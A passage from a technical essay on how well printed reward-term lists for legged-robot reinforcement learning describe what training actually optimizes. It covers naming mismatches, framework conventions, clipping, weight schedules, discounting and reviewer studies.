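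Removing the termination penalty of −200 would only lower the first figure from 14 meters to 10, because most of what the robot loses in a fall is the reward it would have earned by staying up. To raise the figure to a full kilometer between falls, the engineer would have to list a weight of about −49,000. There is no agreed standard for robot falls comparable to the crash rates of human drivers, so a reviewer has to decide what fall rate is acceptable. The 14-meter figure at least gives the reviewer a specific rate to judge.

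These calculations leave out discounting, as Knox and colleagues did, and for H1 the result depends on that choice. With the discount factor of 0.99 that Sabatini and colleagues used for PPO, the walk that ends in a fall has a return of 3.9 at the start of the episode, against 2.0 for standing still. The fall is ten seconds away, so it has little effect on the discounted return.

It can be hard to tell even which weights apply. H1's configuration class inherits from a general one and lists only the changes, so it contains no torque weight of its own. It also removes the vertical velocity penalty, so the ANYmal figures for bouncing don't carry over. The torque figure may not either. In the example training log in Arm's *Train a Humanoid Locomotion Policy with Isaac Lab on DGX Spark*, the torque term is 0.0000 while the penalties next to it are well above zero. A weight of zero would produce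 this, but a very small contribution would also round to 0.0000.

### What the names and weights leave out

Each of these calculations used something that a table of names and weights doesn't contain:

| Calculation | What the reader needs besides names and weights |
|---|---|
| Reward for standing still | The width of the tracking curve, and the range of commands |
| Price of torque | Which joints the term covers |
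| Price of contacts | The force threshold and the body parts that count |
| Value of feet air time | Whether the function pays at every step or only on landing, the threshold, and the step length |
| Cost of a fall | The step length, the conditions that end an episode, and the discount factor |

The weak incentive at slow speeds hardly affects training unless the simulator often commands speeds below 0.3 m/s. In that case, the robot spends much of its time in the region where standing still earns a high reward.

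Conditions that end an episode vary between frameworks. In Genesis World's *Training a locomotion policy with RL*, an example for the Go2 robot, the episode ends when the body leans more than 10 degrees to the side, forward or back. A reader would call that a stumble, but the robot loses its future reward just as in a fall. Genesis World multiplies its terms by the step length, as Isaac Lab does, so its weights are also rates per second.

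LeggedGym-Ex's *legged robot config* raises negative totals to zero by default. Two clumsy motions with negative totals therefore get the same score, and the trade-offs calculated above don't apply to them. The page also gives a default of 0.25 for the divisor in the tracking curve, which matches Isaac Lab's curve with std at 0.5. A reader has to know both conventions, not just the names, to reuse the tracking figures.

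A reviewer with access to the code can look most of this up in an afternoon. A reader who has only the table in a paper's appendix cannot do some of the calculations and has to guess at defaults for others.

### Whether readers do the arithmetic

The driving study suggests that even reward designers often don't do these sums. Seven of the nine rewards failed a test that takes a few minutes, although journals or conferences had accepted the papers. Eight groups of authors told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards, and all eight had worked by trial and error, training a policy on a weighted sum and changing the weights or terms until they liked the result.

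Trial and error would expose a reward that taught the car to crash constantly, but not one that only ranks a crash above staying parked, because the designers never see the ranking. They also had little reason to look at returns. Of eight closely studied papers whose rewards included hints about how to drive, only three reported the return of the trained policies. Some designers may have known about the odd ranking and not minded, because their cars learned to drive.

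Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, asked 11 reinforcement learning practitioners to choose between pairs of reward functions. All 11 had done research in the field, and about four in five had taken graduate courses in it.

The task was a smaller version of Singh and colleagues' grid world, with 16 squares instead of 36 and the same goal of spending as little time hungry as possible. Most of the reward functions came from practitioners. Booth and colleagues (2023) had collected them in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* and found that practitioners struggled to design good rewards for this world.

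Participants read the rules, took a short quiz and played the game. They then saw how a supposed expert had ranked 12 recorded runs, with a video of each. In four rounds, they had to pick the reward function that better matched the expert's preferences. The researchers trained agents on every reward with three learning algorithms, 18 combinations of settings and ten random seeds, and counted a choice as successful if the chosen reward led to better agents.

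Every participant worked under three conditions. In one, they had the reward functions, the rules, the ranking and the videos. In another, they also saw a score for how well each reward function agreed with the expert. In the third, they saw the score and a chart comparing the two rankings.

The score extends the preference test from a single pair of drives to many. For every pair that the expert ranked, the software works out which one the reward function scores higher and counts the agreements and disagreements. Without ties, the score is

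(agreements − disagreements) / (agreements + disagreements)

so it runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. A correction handles ties. The researchers illustrate it with a car that gets 10 for arriving, 0 for staying parked and −50 for crashing. A gamble with a 90% chance of arriving and a 10% chance of crashing is worth 4, so this reward ranks the gamble above staying parked, and most people wouldn't. The reward agrees with them on the other five pairs, and the score is 4/6, or 0.67. The H1 reward under a 1 m/s command would get the same score from a reviewer who would rather the robot stood still than risk a fall one time in ten.

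With only the reward functions, participants chose correctly 65% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Six of the 11 did no better than chance. Participants chose correctly 93% of the time with the score, and 95% with the score and the chart. Both improvements were statistically significant. One participant wrote that it was "very hard to just look at the reward function and guess what will happen".

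Participants took about 11 minutes on average with the reward functions alone and five and a half with the score, though the difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Six people spent longer without the score and still chose worse. Three others got every choice right without help, so some people can do this unaided.

Another participant said the recorded runs contained everything needed to decide, but that working through them on paper would be hard and slow. This is consistent with the findings on driving rewards. The information was available and the arithmetic was simple, but there was a lot of it, and most people judged by eye. When software did the arithmetic, nearly everyone chose well.

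The 93% probably overstates how well the method works. The "expert" was the same measure of hunger that the researchers used to decide which reward was better, so showing participants the score came close to giving them the answer. A real expert would rank runs less consistently, and the study doesn't count the time that ranking takes. The 65% is more useful to a reviewer, but it comes from 11 people and a toy problem.

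### How far this carries over to robots

A robot's reward list is harder to read than a grid-world reward. The grid-world rewards depended only on whether the agent was hungry and whether it was thirsty. The ANYmal list has nine terms and the G1 list has eighteen, and most of them depend on how fast dozens of quantities are changing, updated fifty times a second. A reviewer can imagine an agent walking to the water, but few people can imagine a joint acceleration of 114 rad/s² or say how often a trotting robot reaches it.

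The robot locomotion list is easier in one respect, because its tracking terms state the goal directly. A reader who assumed that the robot would roughly follow its commands would often be right without doing any arithmetic. In the grid world, the agent has to drink before it can eat, and rewards that seem sensible to a person can fail because of that extra step.

The two studies also test different parts of an audit. Knox and colleagues ranked drives they had already specified, and a reviewer with the full specification can do those calculations with a script. Muslimani and colleagues asked which reward would produce a better agent, which is closer to prediction because participants had to work out what a learner would do with the reward, including whether it would learn at all. The participants' 65% therefore doesn't show that reviewers can't rank two gaits.

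Success in automated reward design is weak evidence that a language model can tell from reward code how a robot will move. In the methods that *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* compares, a model can do well by reacting to training results instead.

An experiment on reward lists for locomotion could separate these abilities. Researchers would collect a few dozen lists for velocity tracking, train several policies on each with different random seeds, and record the robots walking. They would plant faults in some lists, such as a penalty with the wrong sign, a contact threshold too high to have any effect, or a misspelled setting that leaves an old weight in force. The reviewers would be robotics engineers who had not seen the lists before.

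One group of reviewers would get the printed table of names and weights. Another would get the configuration, the code and the full specification. A third would get all of that and a script that calculates the return of any recording. Every reviewer would look for the planted faults, say which of two recorded gaits the reward scores higher, and choose which of two videos shows the policy trained on the list they were given. The other video would show a policy trained on a slightly different list, for example one without the air-time term.

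To tell whether reviewers were reading the reward or just picking the robot that walked better, the study would need another group that sees the videos without a list, and some lists that produce visibly bad walking. Giving a language model the same materials would take little extra work and would test it on reading alone.

If reviewers with only the table found the faults and ranked the gaits correctly, the first view would hold for ordinary practice. If they needed the code and the script, the table would be an index, as in the second view. If even reviewers with the script could not match policies to lists, the third view would gain support, because they would know the exact reward and still be unable to predict what training produces.

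The experiment would have to be larger than the one with 11 practitioners. If readers' true success rate were 65%, the experiment would need about 85 independent choices to have a four-in-five chance of showing a significant difference from guessing. Choices by the same person on similar lists are not independent, so it would need more than that.

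## Whether a term's name says what its code computes

The arithmetic on the ANYmal list needed the formula behind each name, which came from Isaac Lab's code. A reviewer who has only the list must guess the formulas. LeggedGym-Ex checks that every list entry has a function, but it compares only names, so it would accept a "_reward_torques" function that returned the robot's height. The check also doesn't flag functions that have no list entry. Those functions never run, so a reviewer who browses the code can find terms that training didn't use.

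Names and code come apart in several ways, and some of them are much easier to catch than others.

### Same label, different mathematics

Isaac Lab's shared file contains 26 term functions, and their names follow a loose convention. "joint_vel_l1" adds up absolute joint velocities, "joint_vel_l2" adds up their squares, and names ending in "exp" use the exponential curve. Ten of the names end in "l2". Nine of those functions square what they measure, as the joint acceleration term on the ANYmal list does. The tenth, body_lin_acc_l2, penalizes the acceleration of chosen body parts and does not square it:

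body_lin_acc_l2 = Σ |acceleration of body part b|

If one shin accelerates at 50 m/s² when the foot lands, the function returns 50, whereas a reader who assumed squares would expect 2,500. Squaring would also change which motions score better, because a squared penalty is twice as large for one impact of 100 m/s² as for two of 50, while the unsquared penalty is the same for both. The only hint in the documentation is that the comment on this function has "L2-kernel" where the comments on the others have "L2 squared kernel".

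The word "posture" means different things in different frameworks. In mjlab, the posture term is exp(−mean(error² / std²)), where each error is a joint's distance from its default position, so the term equals 1 when every joint is at its default. *Reward Porting*, UniLab's guide to moving reward terms into its framework, uses "posture penalty" for a function that adds up how far joints have gone past their limits. A robot in a deep crouch with every joint inside its limits would get a low reward from the first and no penalty from the second.

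mjlab's version takes a mean over the joints, so its value also depends on how many joints the robot has. If one joint is two std away from its default and the rest are at theirs, the term is 0.72 on a robot with 12 joints and 0.87 on one with 29. Isaac Lab's nearest equivalent, joint_deviation_l1, takes a sum, so the same deviation adds the same penalty on either robot.

Terms about energy vary even more. LeggedGym-Ex explains its squared-torque penalty as a measure for energy efficiency, and its guide also has a sample term that uses power, meaning torque times joint speed. mjlab has a term called electrical_power_cost that counts only positive mechanical power. For a single joint with a torque of 20 N·m, the three measures are:

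| What the joint is doing | Squared torque | Power in LeggedGym-Ex's sample | mjlab's electrical_power_cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holding still | 400 | 0 W | 0 W |
| Pushing at 5 rad/s | 400 | 100 W | 100 W |
| Braking at 5 rad/s | 400 | 100 W | 0 W |

A real motor draws current to hold a load still, and that current heats its windings. Despite its name, the mjlab term does not penalize a robot for standing with bent knees.

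### Same number, different meaning

UniLab's guide describes reward terms as "where most porting bugs hide", meaning mistakes made when moving code from one framework to another. The claim comes from the developers' experience rather than a count of bugs, but two examples show how easily such mistakes happen.

Legged Gym, an older codebase with the same naming rule as LeggedGym-Ex, also has the same convention for the width of the tracking curve, so a tracking_sigma of 0.25 there corresponds to a std of 0.5 in Isaac Lab. If an engineer copies 0.25 across unchanged, the curve becomes much narrower:

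| Velocity error | tracking_sigma = 0.25 | std = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m/s | 0.96 | 0.85 |
| 0.25 m/s | 0.78 | 0.37 |
| 0.5 m/s | 0.37 | 0.02 |
| 1.0 m/s | 0.02 | 0.0000001 |

The difference in the last row is probably the most harmful, because training starts there. A robot that stands still under a 1 m/s command gains about 0.02 from its first 0.1 m/s of forward speed with the original setting, and about 0.000002 with the copied one. With the copied setting, it would have to learn to walk from slower commands, if the simulator includes any. A reviewer comparing the two lists would see the same name, weight and 0.25 in both.

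The sign can also flip. In Isaac Lab the action-rate function returns a positive number, and a negative weight turns it into a penalty. UniLab's sample version already returns a negative number:

action rate (UniLab) = −Σ (this action − last action)²

An engineer who copied the ANYmal weight of −0.01 would multiply two negatives and reward the policy for jerky actions. A change of 0.57 in each of twelve outputs at every step would add 0.039 per second to the reward instead of subtracting it. UniLab's sample penalties for joint limits and termination are also negative. The termination function multiplies by its own penalty setting before any weight applies, so an engineer who entered 200 as both the setting and the weight would get a penalty of 40,000.

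UniLab's *Task Config Translation Cheatsheet* lists the weight fields of Isaac Lab, Legged Gym and UniLab as equivalents in one row. It has no row for the sign of a term, the width of the tracking curve or scaling by the step length. An engineer who followed only the table would make both of the mistakes above.

### Conditions and scope that the name omits

Feet air time has more conditions than any other common term. In LeggedGym-Ex, for example, the function returns:

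Σ (time in the air − 0.3 s), over feet that have just landed, if the commanded speed is above 0.2 m/s

A robot commanded to turn on the spot gets no reward from this term, because the condition checks only the forward and sideways commands. Steps shorter than 0.3 seconds reduce the reward, so a robot that never lifts its feet scores higher on this "bonus" than one that takes quick steps.

The threshold determines which gaits earn reward. A robot that keeps each foot in the air for 0.4 seconds gains 0.1 per landing in LeggedGym-Ex. Bai and colleagues use a half-second threshold in *HORIZON*, so the same gait loses 0.1 per landing there. UniLab's sample makes the threshold configurable and does not check the command, so a robot told to stand still would earn reward for stepping in place.

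Isaac Lab's base_height_l2 squares the difference between the body's height and a target height. It measures height from the zero level of the simulated world unless the engineer passes it a terrain sensor, in which case it measures from the ground under the robot. If ANYmal stands at the target height on a platform 40 cm high, the term returns 0 with the sensor and 0.16 without it. With a weight of −10, the 0.16 would become a penalty of 1.6 per second, which is more than the reward of 1.5 for perfect tracking. Because the sensor is a parameter, both versions have the same name and weight in a printed list.

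The vertical velocity term on the ANYmal list, lin_vel_z_l2, has a similar problem. It measures velocity along the robot's own vertical axis, which tilts with the body. If the robot climbs a 20-degree slope at 1 m/s with its body tilted to match the slope, its velocity along that axis is zero, and so is the penalty. If it keeps its body level, its velocity along the axis is 0.34 m/s and the penalty is 0.23 per second. The term therefore favors tilting with the slope, which a reader would not gather from "vertical velocity".

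A term can also be capped. joint_vel_limits adds up how far each joint's speed exceeds a soft limit, but it counts at most 1 rad/s of excess per joint. According to a comment in the code, the cap avoids huge penalties. A joint that is 1 rad/s over the limit gets the same penalty as one that is 12 rad/s over, so slowing the second joint slightly doesn't reduce its penalty.

applied_torque_limits works with some motor models only. Isaac Lab can simulate a motor explicitly, in which case its own code computes the torque the controller asks for, cuts it to what the motor can deliver and sends the result to the physics engine. The term measures the difference:

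applied_torque_limits = Σ |torque applied − torque requested|

If the controller asks for 100 N·m and the motor can deliver only 80, the term returns the difference, 20. With an implicit motor, the physics engine does the control itself, and Isaac Lab cannot retrieve the torque the engine applied. The documentation warns that the term does not work with implicit motors, but an engineer can still add it to such a robot's list, and it will look like a safeguard.

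Even a termination penalty can depend on such a detail. Isaac Lab's is_terminated_term function penalizes chosen end conditions and adds them up, so it returns 2 for a fall that triggers two at once, such as a trunk contact and a tilt limit. With the H1 humanoid's weight of −200, the penalty for that fall would be 8 instead of 4.

### Names that describe something else

Isaac Lab's desired_contacts returns 1 when none of the chosen body parts touches anything, and 0 otherwise. It therefore needs a negative weight to encourage contact, and a reader who saw only the name and a weight of −1 might mistakenly report a sign error.

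flat_orientation_l2 is less likely to cause trouble but easy to misjudge. It squares the sideways and forward parts of the gravity direction as seen from the body, which works out to the squared sine of the tilt angle. The value is 0.03 at 10 degrees and 1 at 90 degrees, and it falls back to 0 when the robot lies flat on its back. This doesn't matter if a fall ends the episode. It would matter for a robot learning to get up.

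The LeggedGym-Ex guide contains several sample reward terms whose names and comments don't match their formulas. A team that trained with this tutorial code would probably notice something odd, but a competent engineer can make the same mistakes in a dozen lines of code.

One sample, gait_symmetry, is meant to encourage symmetric leg movements. It takes the joint angles of the left and right front legs at the same instant and squares the differences, then does the same for the rear legs, and adds 0.1 times the squared differences in joint velocity. In a trot, however, the left and right legs of each pair are half a cycle apart. Suppose a joint swings by an angle A on either side of its middle position, with ω as the stride frequency in radians per second:

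left joint = A sin(ωt)

right joint = A sin(ωt + π) = −A sin(ωt)

The difference is 2A sin(ωt), and its square averages 2A² over a stride. The difference in velocity is 2Aω cos(ωt), and its square averages 2A²ω². The average penalty for one pair of joints is therefore

2A² (1 + 0.1ω²)

With a swing of 0.3 radians (17 degrees) and two strides per second, this comes to about 3.0. If the hips and knees of both leg pairs swing this way, the four pairs of joints bring the term to about 12. At the guide's weight of −0.01, the robot loses 0.12 reward per second, as much as it would lose for missing its commanded speed by 0.18 m/s.

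The term penalizes the ordinary walking gait of a four-legged robot but gives no penalty to gaits that most engineers would want to avoid, such as hopping on all four feet or bounding, in which the two front legs move together and then the two rear legs do. To measure what its name describes, the term would have to compare each left leg's motion with that of the right leg half a stride earlier.

The function also assumes that the joints come in a fixed order, leg by leg. If the simulator lists all the hips first and then all the knees, the code compares unrelated joints and raises no error. If the robot's left and right hips use opposite signs for outward movement, the function penalizes even a perfectly mirrored stance.

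Another sample appears under advice on avoiding reward hacking, behavior that scores well in a way the designer did not want. The guide's first version returns the robot's forward velocity, and the guide warns that the robot "can just stand still". The improved version multiplies the velocity by a variable called is_moving, which the comment describes as requiring active stepping. But is_moving tests whether the *commanded* speed is above 0.1 m/s. When the robot is commanded to move, both versions return the same number, so a robot that stands still instead gets zero from both. The change only removes the reward when the command is to stand. Both versions also reward a robot for drifting forward when told to walk sideways and penalize it for obeying a command to walk backward.

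A sample reward term called energy_efficiency divides forward velocity by power plus 0.01. Walking at 1 m/s on 200 watts scores 0.005. A robot that locks its joints and topples forward at 0.5 m/s uses no mechanical power, so it scores 50. At the guide's weight of 0.1, that adds 5 per second to the reward during the fall, compared with 1.5 per second for perfect tracking at the guide's example weights.

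The foot_placement sample rewards the robot for placing its feet near target points around its body, but it doesn't rotate those points to match the direction the robot faces. With two feet on the ground and placed exactly right, the robot scores 1 when it faces along the simulator's x-axis and 0.014 when it faces 30 degrees off that axis. The sample also counts only feet that touch the ground, so a robot in mid-jump gets the full score.

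### Weights inside the function

A term that combines several quantities has weights of its own, and the list does not show them. LeggedGym-Ex's base_stability sample, which combines tilt, height and rotation in one exponential, appears in the list as a single entry with weight 0.5. When the combined error s is small, exp(−s / 0.5) is close to 1 − 2s, so the entry contributes roughly

0.5 − (tilt error + height error + 0.1 × rotation error)

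The one visible weight therefore covers three penalties with effective weights of about 1, 1 and 0.1. If an engineer doubled the 0.1 in the function, the reward would change, but comparing the old and new lists would not reveal it.

The rotation error in this sample also includes turning. A robot that follows a command to turn at 1 rad/s gets 0.41 per second from the term, compared with 0.5 for a robot that doesn't turn. A reader would probably expect "base stability" to cover wobbling but not turning.

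A list can also have the opposite problem, a weight that no function uses. In June 2026, NVIDIA removed a setting called rew_scale_cart_pos from an Isaac Lab task in which a cart balances two pendulums. According to Isaac Lab's *Extensions Changelog*, its default was zero and no reward term had ever used it. Raising it would not have changed the reward.

### Terms that changed under the same name

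A software update can change the values a term returns even if nobody edits the list or the term function. In Isaac Lab's changelog, which covers January 2023 to June 2026, most of the entries relevant to rewards concern the data that term functions read.

| Date | What changed | Current terms that read this data |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | Torque for implicit motors, always zero until then, became an estimate | joint_torques_l2 |
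| June 2024 | The gravity direction came from the simulation's settings instead of a fixed "straight down" | flat_orientation_l2 |
| August 2024 | Body acceleration came from the physics engine instead of differences between steps | body_lin_acc_l2 |
| July 2025 | The DC motor model got a new torque limit for braking | joint_torques_l2, applied_torque_limits |
| November 2025 | The threshold for reporting a contact fell from 1.0 to 0 | undesired_contacts, desired_contacts, contact_forces |
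| January 2026 | The four numbers that describe an orientation changed order | Any custom term that picks them out by position |

The January 2024 change is the most serious of these changes, because a torque penalty that read the old value for an implicit motor would have been zero whatever its weight. A reviewer would have seen the penalty in the list and found nothing wrong with its code. The contact change should matter little to a term with its own force threshold of 1 or more, and the gravity change makes no difference to a robot under ordinary gravity.

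The change to orientations could be just as serious for custom code. For an upright robot facing forward, a term that read the first of the four numbers would get 1 before the update and 0 after it. NVIDIA provided a tool that searches code for hard-coded orientations, and later added an optional warning at run time.

On March 10, 2024, Isaac Lab gained a reward term for penalizing specific terminations, the conditions that end an episode. An update nine days later introduced a bug that mixed up the values of the individual conditions, and NVIDIA fixed it on April 4. Between that update and the fix, a penalty meant for one kind of failure could have applied to another.

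The other entry concerns a condition that should end the episode when a joint exceeds its torque limit. In April 2024, NVIDIA renamed it joint_effort_out_of_limit in a set of changes meant to avoid confusion. The function was short, clearly named and in a shared file, but in August 2025 NVIDIA reported that its logic was backward. It flagged a violation when the applied and requested torques were equal, which is exactly when the motor is within its limits. Anyone who trained with the faulty condition would have seen episodes end almost at once, so few people were probably using it.

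### When the names are reliable

Someone who trusts reward lists can reply that most of this is easy to check. Isaac Lab's term functions are public and typically two to five lines long, so a reviewer could read all 26 in about an hour. NVIDIA documents several of the catches next to the code, including the terrain sensor, the restriction to explicit motors and the double count for terminations, and it keeps a dated public changelog.

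The reply is convincing for lists like ANYmal's. A reader who knew Isaac Lab's naming convention could correctly guess most of the nine formulas used on flat ground. The main exceptions are feet air time, whose name leaves out its conditions, and action rate, which is a difference per step rather than per second. The worst mismatches are in LeggedGym-Ex's samples, which are the sort of code an engineer writes for one project and nobody else reads.

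The reply is weaker for terms outside the shared file. mjlab leaves each task to define functions for its own objective, such as velocity tracking, so each task may compute the most important term on a walking robot's list differently. Isaac Lab also leaves feet air time to individual tasks. A reviewer who has checked the shared functions still has to check these task-specific ones.

Testing is also less thorough than "tested" might suggest. The changelog records unit tests, which check pieces of code against known answers, for mathematical functions, motor models, sensors and simulated robots. None of its entries for the core package mentions a unit test for a reward term, though such tests may exist without an entry. Reward term functions are no less likely to contain mistakes than the function that inverts rotations, which a June 2025 release corrected while adding a test for it.

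A term's name therefore reliably describes what its code computes only if the list uses shared functions without modification, the reviewer knows the software version, and the parameters appear beside the weights. A table in a paper's appendix often omits the version and the parameters.

### Tests that would settle the question

A project could remove most of the doubt by publishing, with its reward list, the exact versions of the framework and physics engine, every parameter of every term, and a unit test for each term on motions with known answers. These tests have been easier to write since February 2026, when Isaac Lab added mock robots and sensors that let a test set joint angles, velocities and contact forces without starting the simulator.

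Some useful tests would be:

| Term | Motion in the test | Answer a reader would expect | Answer from the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| body_lin_acc_l2 | One body part accelerates at 10 m/s² | 100 | 10 |
| base_height_l2, no terrain sensor | Correct height in a pit 30 cm deep | 0 | 0.09 |
| joint_vel_limits | One joint is 5 rad/s over its soft limit | 5 | 1 |
| flat_orientation_l2 | The robot lies on its back | More than at 90 degrees | 0 |
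| gait_symmetry (LeggedGym-Ex) | A trot, then a bound | The same for both | About 12, then 0 |
| foot_placement (LeggedGym-Ex) | All four feet are in the air | 0 | 1 |

Someone other than the function's author should write down the expected answers, preferably from the name and the printed parameters alone. An author testing their own gait_symmetry function would probably check that two legs in the same position score zero, and the test would pass.

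The tests should also include the weight. UniLab's action-rate function does what its author intended, and the error appears only when someone multiplies it by a weight from another framework. Checking that a jerkier motion lowers the total reward would catch this error under either sign convention.

Tests with mock robots would not reveal the problem with implicit motors, because the test supplies the torque. To catch changes like that, a project would need to run a short recorded sequence of actions through the full simulator, store each term's total, and repeat the run after every update. If a term's total changed, someone would need to explain why before comparing new training runs with old ones. These checks don't require training a policy, so they would take very little compute by comparison.

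## Whether the weighted sum is what training maximizes

Checking every term function doesn't establish that training maximizes the weighted sum. The software may alter the sum before passing it to the learning algorithm, or change the weights during training. The algorithm discounts future rewards and adds other incentives, and its objective is averaged over the commands and terrain the simulator generates.

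### Clipping the total

By default, LeggedGym-Ex raises a negative total reward to zero (*legged_robot_config.py*). Suppose a robot early in training earns 0.5 per second for tracking at each of two steps, with penalties of 1.3 per second at one and 3.5 at the other. The totals are −0.8 and −3.0 per second, but the algorithm receives 0 for both, so the reward at these steps does not favor the less clumsy motion.

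Clipping the total reward at zero is useful because staying upright then never scores worse than falling over at once. Without clipping, a policy early in training that loses 0.8 per second indefinitely has a return of −1.6 at a discount factor of 0.99, while one that falls at once has a return of 0. Training would therefore favor the fall unless there were a termination penalty.

The price is that clipping can reverse the ranking of two gaits. Suppose both earn 1.2 per second for tracking. The first has penalties of 0.5 per second at every step. The second has none for four steps and then, when it stamps its feet, 5.0 at the fifth:

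| Gait | Average from the list | Average after clipping |
|---|---|---|
| Steady penalties | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Penalties in bursts | 0.20 | 0.96 |

The software discards most of the penalty for the stamp because it does not let the reward for a time step fall below zero. A gait that concentrates its roughness into short bursts therefore earns more reward than the weights suggest.

A termination penalty would disappear in the same way if the software added it before clipping. LeggedGym-Ex's *legged_robot.py*, which documents the class that runs the training environment, adds it after clipping, so the full penalty reaches the algorithm. A reviewer could easily miss this, because the reward loop in LeggedGym-Ex's guide to custom rewards leaves out the termination term and ends with clipping. The default weight for termination is zero, so unless the engineer changes it, a robot that falls loses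 only its future rewards.

The list of weighted terms alone doesn't show whether the reward is clipped, or at what point in the calculation. The clipping switch is near the weights in the configuration file, but the order of operations is in the code. The per-term episode logs don't show the effect of clipping either, because the software records them before clipping.

mjlab alters rewards in a different way, by replacing invalid values, such as the result of a division by zero, with 0. For a penalty, 0 is the best possible score.

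### Weights that change during training

Engineers often start training with weak penalties and strengthen them later so that the robot learns an easier problem first, which is a form of curriculum learning. Isaac Lab's *Source code for isaaclab.envs.mdp.curriculums* includes a function that replaces a term's weight after a chosen number of steps. For example, an engineer could list the action-rate penalty at −0.01 and have the function change it to −0.1 after 12,000 steps. With 24 steps between policy updates, the change would come at update 500, so the last 300 updates of an 800-update run would use a penalty ten times as large as the one in the reward list.

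A more general function in the same file can change almost any setting during training, including the width of the tracking curve. The engineer supplies the setting's address and a function that calculates its new value.

Some schedules end at the printed weights. *Controlling the Solo12 Quadruped Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a small four-legged robot that could learn to stand still, because standing still keeps several penalties low. The researchers changed the reward to

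r = r_velocity − k × r_penalties

and raised k slowly from 0 to 1. At the end of training, the reward is exactly the one on the list. But training on that reward from the start could produce a robot that stands still, while the schedule aims for one that walks. A reviewer trying to predict the robot's behavior would need the schedule as well as the final weights.

Other schedules depend on how training goes. *CLOT* (2026) trains a humanoid to copy a human operator's movements, and multiplies the penalty scale by 1.000003 at each iteration in which the robots complete enough of the motion. The scale can range from 0.05 to 1.0. If it starts at 0.05, it needs about a million such iterations to reach 1.0, because ln(20) / 0.000003 is roughly 1,000,000. After half a million, every penalty would count for about 22% of its full weight. Readers can't tell from the rule alone where the scale stopped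 in a particular run.

*OmniH2O* (2024), also about a remotely controlled humanoid, does something similar. Its table gives termination a weight of −250, but training also multiplies every negative term by a factor that shrinks when episodes are short and grows when they are long.

A reward term can also be removed during training. Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2022), in *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End*, trained ANYmal to reach a target position by the end of a six-second episode. They added a reward for moving toward the target because the robot would otherwise get no positive reward until the final second. The software removes this term once the main reward reaches half its maximum, and the researchers say it therefore doesn't constrain the final behavior.

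Papers can report such changes clearly. *FT-WBC* (2026), which trains legged robots with arms to cope with faults, has separate reward tables for its two training stages. *Attention-Based Map Encoding for Learning Generalized Legged Locomotion* (2025) uses 14 terms for ANYmal and 16 for a humanoid, then fine-tunes both with extra penalties for moving the joints while standing. Its table marks the added terms in color.

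When a paper prints one list of weights without mentioning a schedule, a reader can't tell whether they come from the start or the end of training. The final weights matter more, because PPO's last updates use only rewards computed with them. But a short final stage may not change a gait the policy learned earlier under different weights.

### The discount factor and the end of an episode

With a time step of 0.02 seconds, a discount factor of 0.99 gives a horizon of 100 steps, or about two seconds. The H1 humanoid's future tracking rewards are therefore worth at most 4, the same as its termination penalty. With a discount factor of 0.999, the horizon would be 20 seconds and the future rewards would be worth up to 40. At these maximums, the penalty's share of the total loss from a fall would drop from half to an eleventh, although its listed weight would still be −200.

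Discounting can also make a robot put off its penalties. Rudin and colleagues found that their target-reaching robot learned to wait until the last moment and then run, because moving incurs more penalties than standing, and at a discount factor of 0.99 a penalty three seconds later counts for 22% as much. To offset this effect of the discount factor, which is a setting of the learning algorithm, they added a penalty for standing still far from the target. They would have been equally happy for the robot to use all of its time or to wait at the target, though a reader of the list might conclude that they wanted prompt movement.

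What training maximizes also depends on how the software treats the end of an episode. Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021) introduced Legged Gym in *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, an earlier paper from the same group. They added the estimated future return whenever an episode reached its 20-second time limit, which raised the total reward by about 10% to 20%. In mjlab, an engineer has to mark which ending conditions are time limits, because the default is to treat them as failures. If the engineer forgets, a robot that has walked perfectly for a whole episode loses its future rewards as if it had fallen.

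The target-reaching robot had a fixed deadline and could observe the time remaining, so the researchers left out the estimate. As a result, nothing that happened after the deadline affected the return. They had to spread the main reward over the final second, because with a shorter window the robot learned to jump or lean toward the target just before the end, which would have made a real robot crash.

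The definition of failure also differs between frameworks. Genesis World's example ends the episode at a lean of 10 degrees. LeggedGym-Ex ends it when excessive tilt or a forbidden contact lasts more than 0.1 seconds, with a default tilt threshold of about 84 degrees. A robot leaning at 45 degrees would lose all future rewards in Genesis World's example but could continue in LeggedGym-Ex.

*Light-Loco-Parkour* (2026) states that its walking policy has two essential objectives, "to follow the velocity command and to avoid terminating". The second objective is undefined without the termination conditions, which engineers specify separately from the reward terms.

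### Rewards and losses that the learning algorithm adds

The most common addition is an entropy bonus, which favors random variation in actions so that the policy keeps trying new movements during training. LeggedGym-Ex sets the bonus coefficient to 0.01 by default. The bonus is part of the policy update formula, not the reward, so it has no per-second rate that a reviewer could compare with the weights.

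*RSL-RL* (Schwarke, Mittal and colleagues, 2025) describes a widely used training library for robots with two further optional additions. One is a curiosity reward based on Random Network Distillation, which uses a neural network with fixed random weights and a second network that learns to predict the first one's output. The prediction error is large in situations the robot has rarely encountered, so using the error as a reward encourages the robot to seek them out. Engineers can limit the reward to part of the robot's state, such as the position of an object.

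The library's developers say this can greatly reduce the need for hand-written terms. They cite an earlier project in which a robot learned to open a door while balancing on two legs, using a single yes-or-no task reward. A reviewer of that reward list would see almost nothing about how the robot came to explore the door. They also could not recompute the curiosity reward from a recording of the motion, because it depends on what the second network had learned by that point in training.

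The other addition uses the robot's left-right symmetry. The library adds mirrored copies of the robot's experience to the training data, which makes its behavior more symmetric, and an optional symmetry loss strengthens the effect. A policy could therefore be pushed strongly toward symmetry even if its reward list has no symmetry term. Such a loss typically compares the policy's action with its action in the mirrored situation, and a trot can satisfy it. The gait_symmetry sample in LeggedGym-Ex, however, penalizes a trot, so a list that includes a symmetry term could discourage a normal gait.

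Other groups have extended the library with adversarial style rewards. A second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish the robot's movements from reference recordings, and the robot earns reward when the discriminator classifies its movements as recorded. Even if the list included this reward with a name and a weight, a reviewer would need the recordings to know what style it encourages.

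Some extensions move limits out of the reward. Schwarke and colleagues mention Constraints as Terminations, a method in which violating a limit, such as a maximum torque, ends the episode with some probability. LeggedGym-Ex's configuration has a section for it. A reviewer who found no torque-limit penalty on the list of reward terms might wrongly report that nothing discourages excessive torque.

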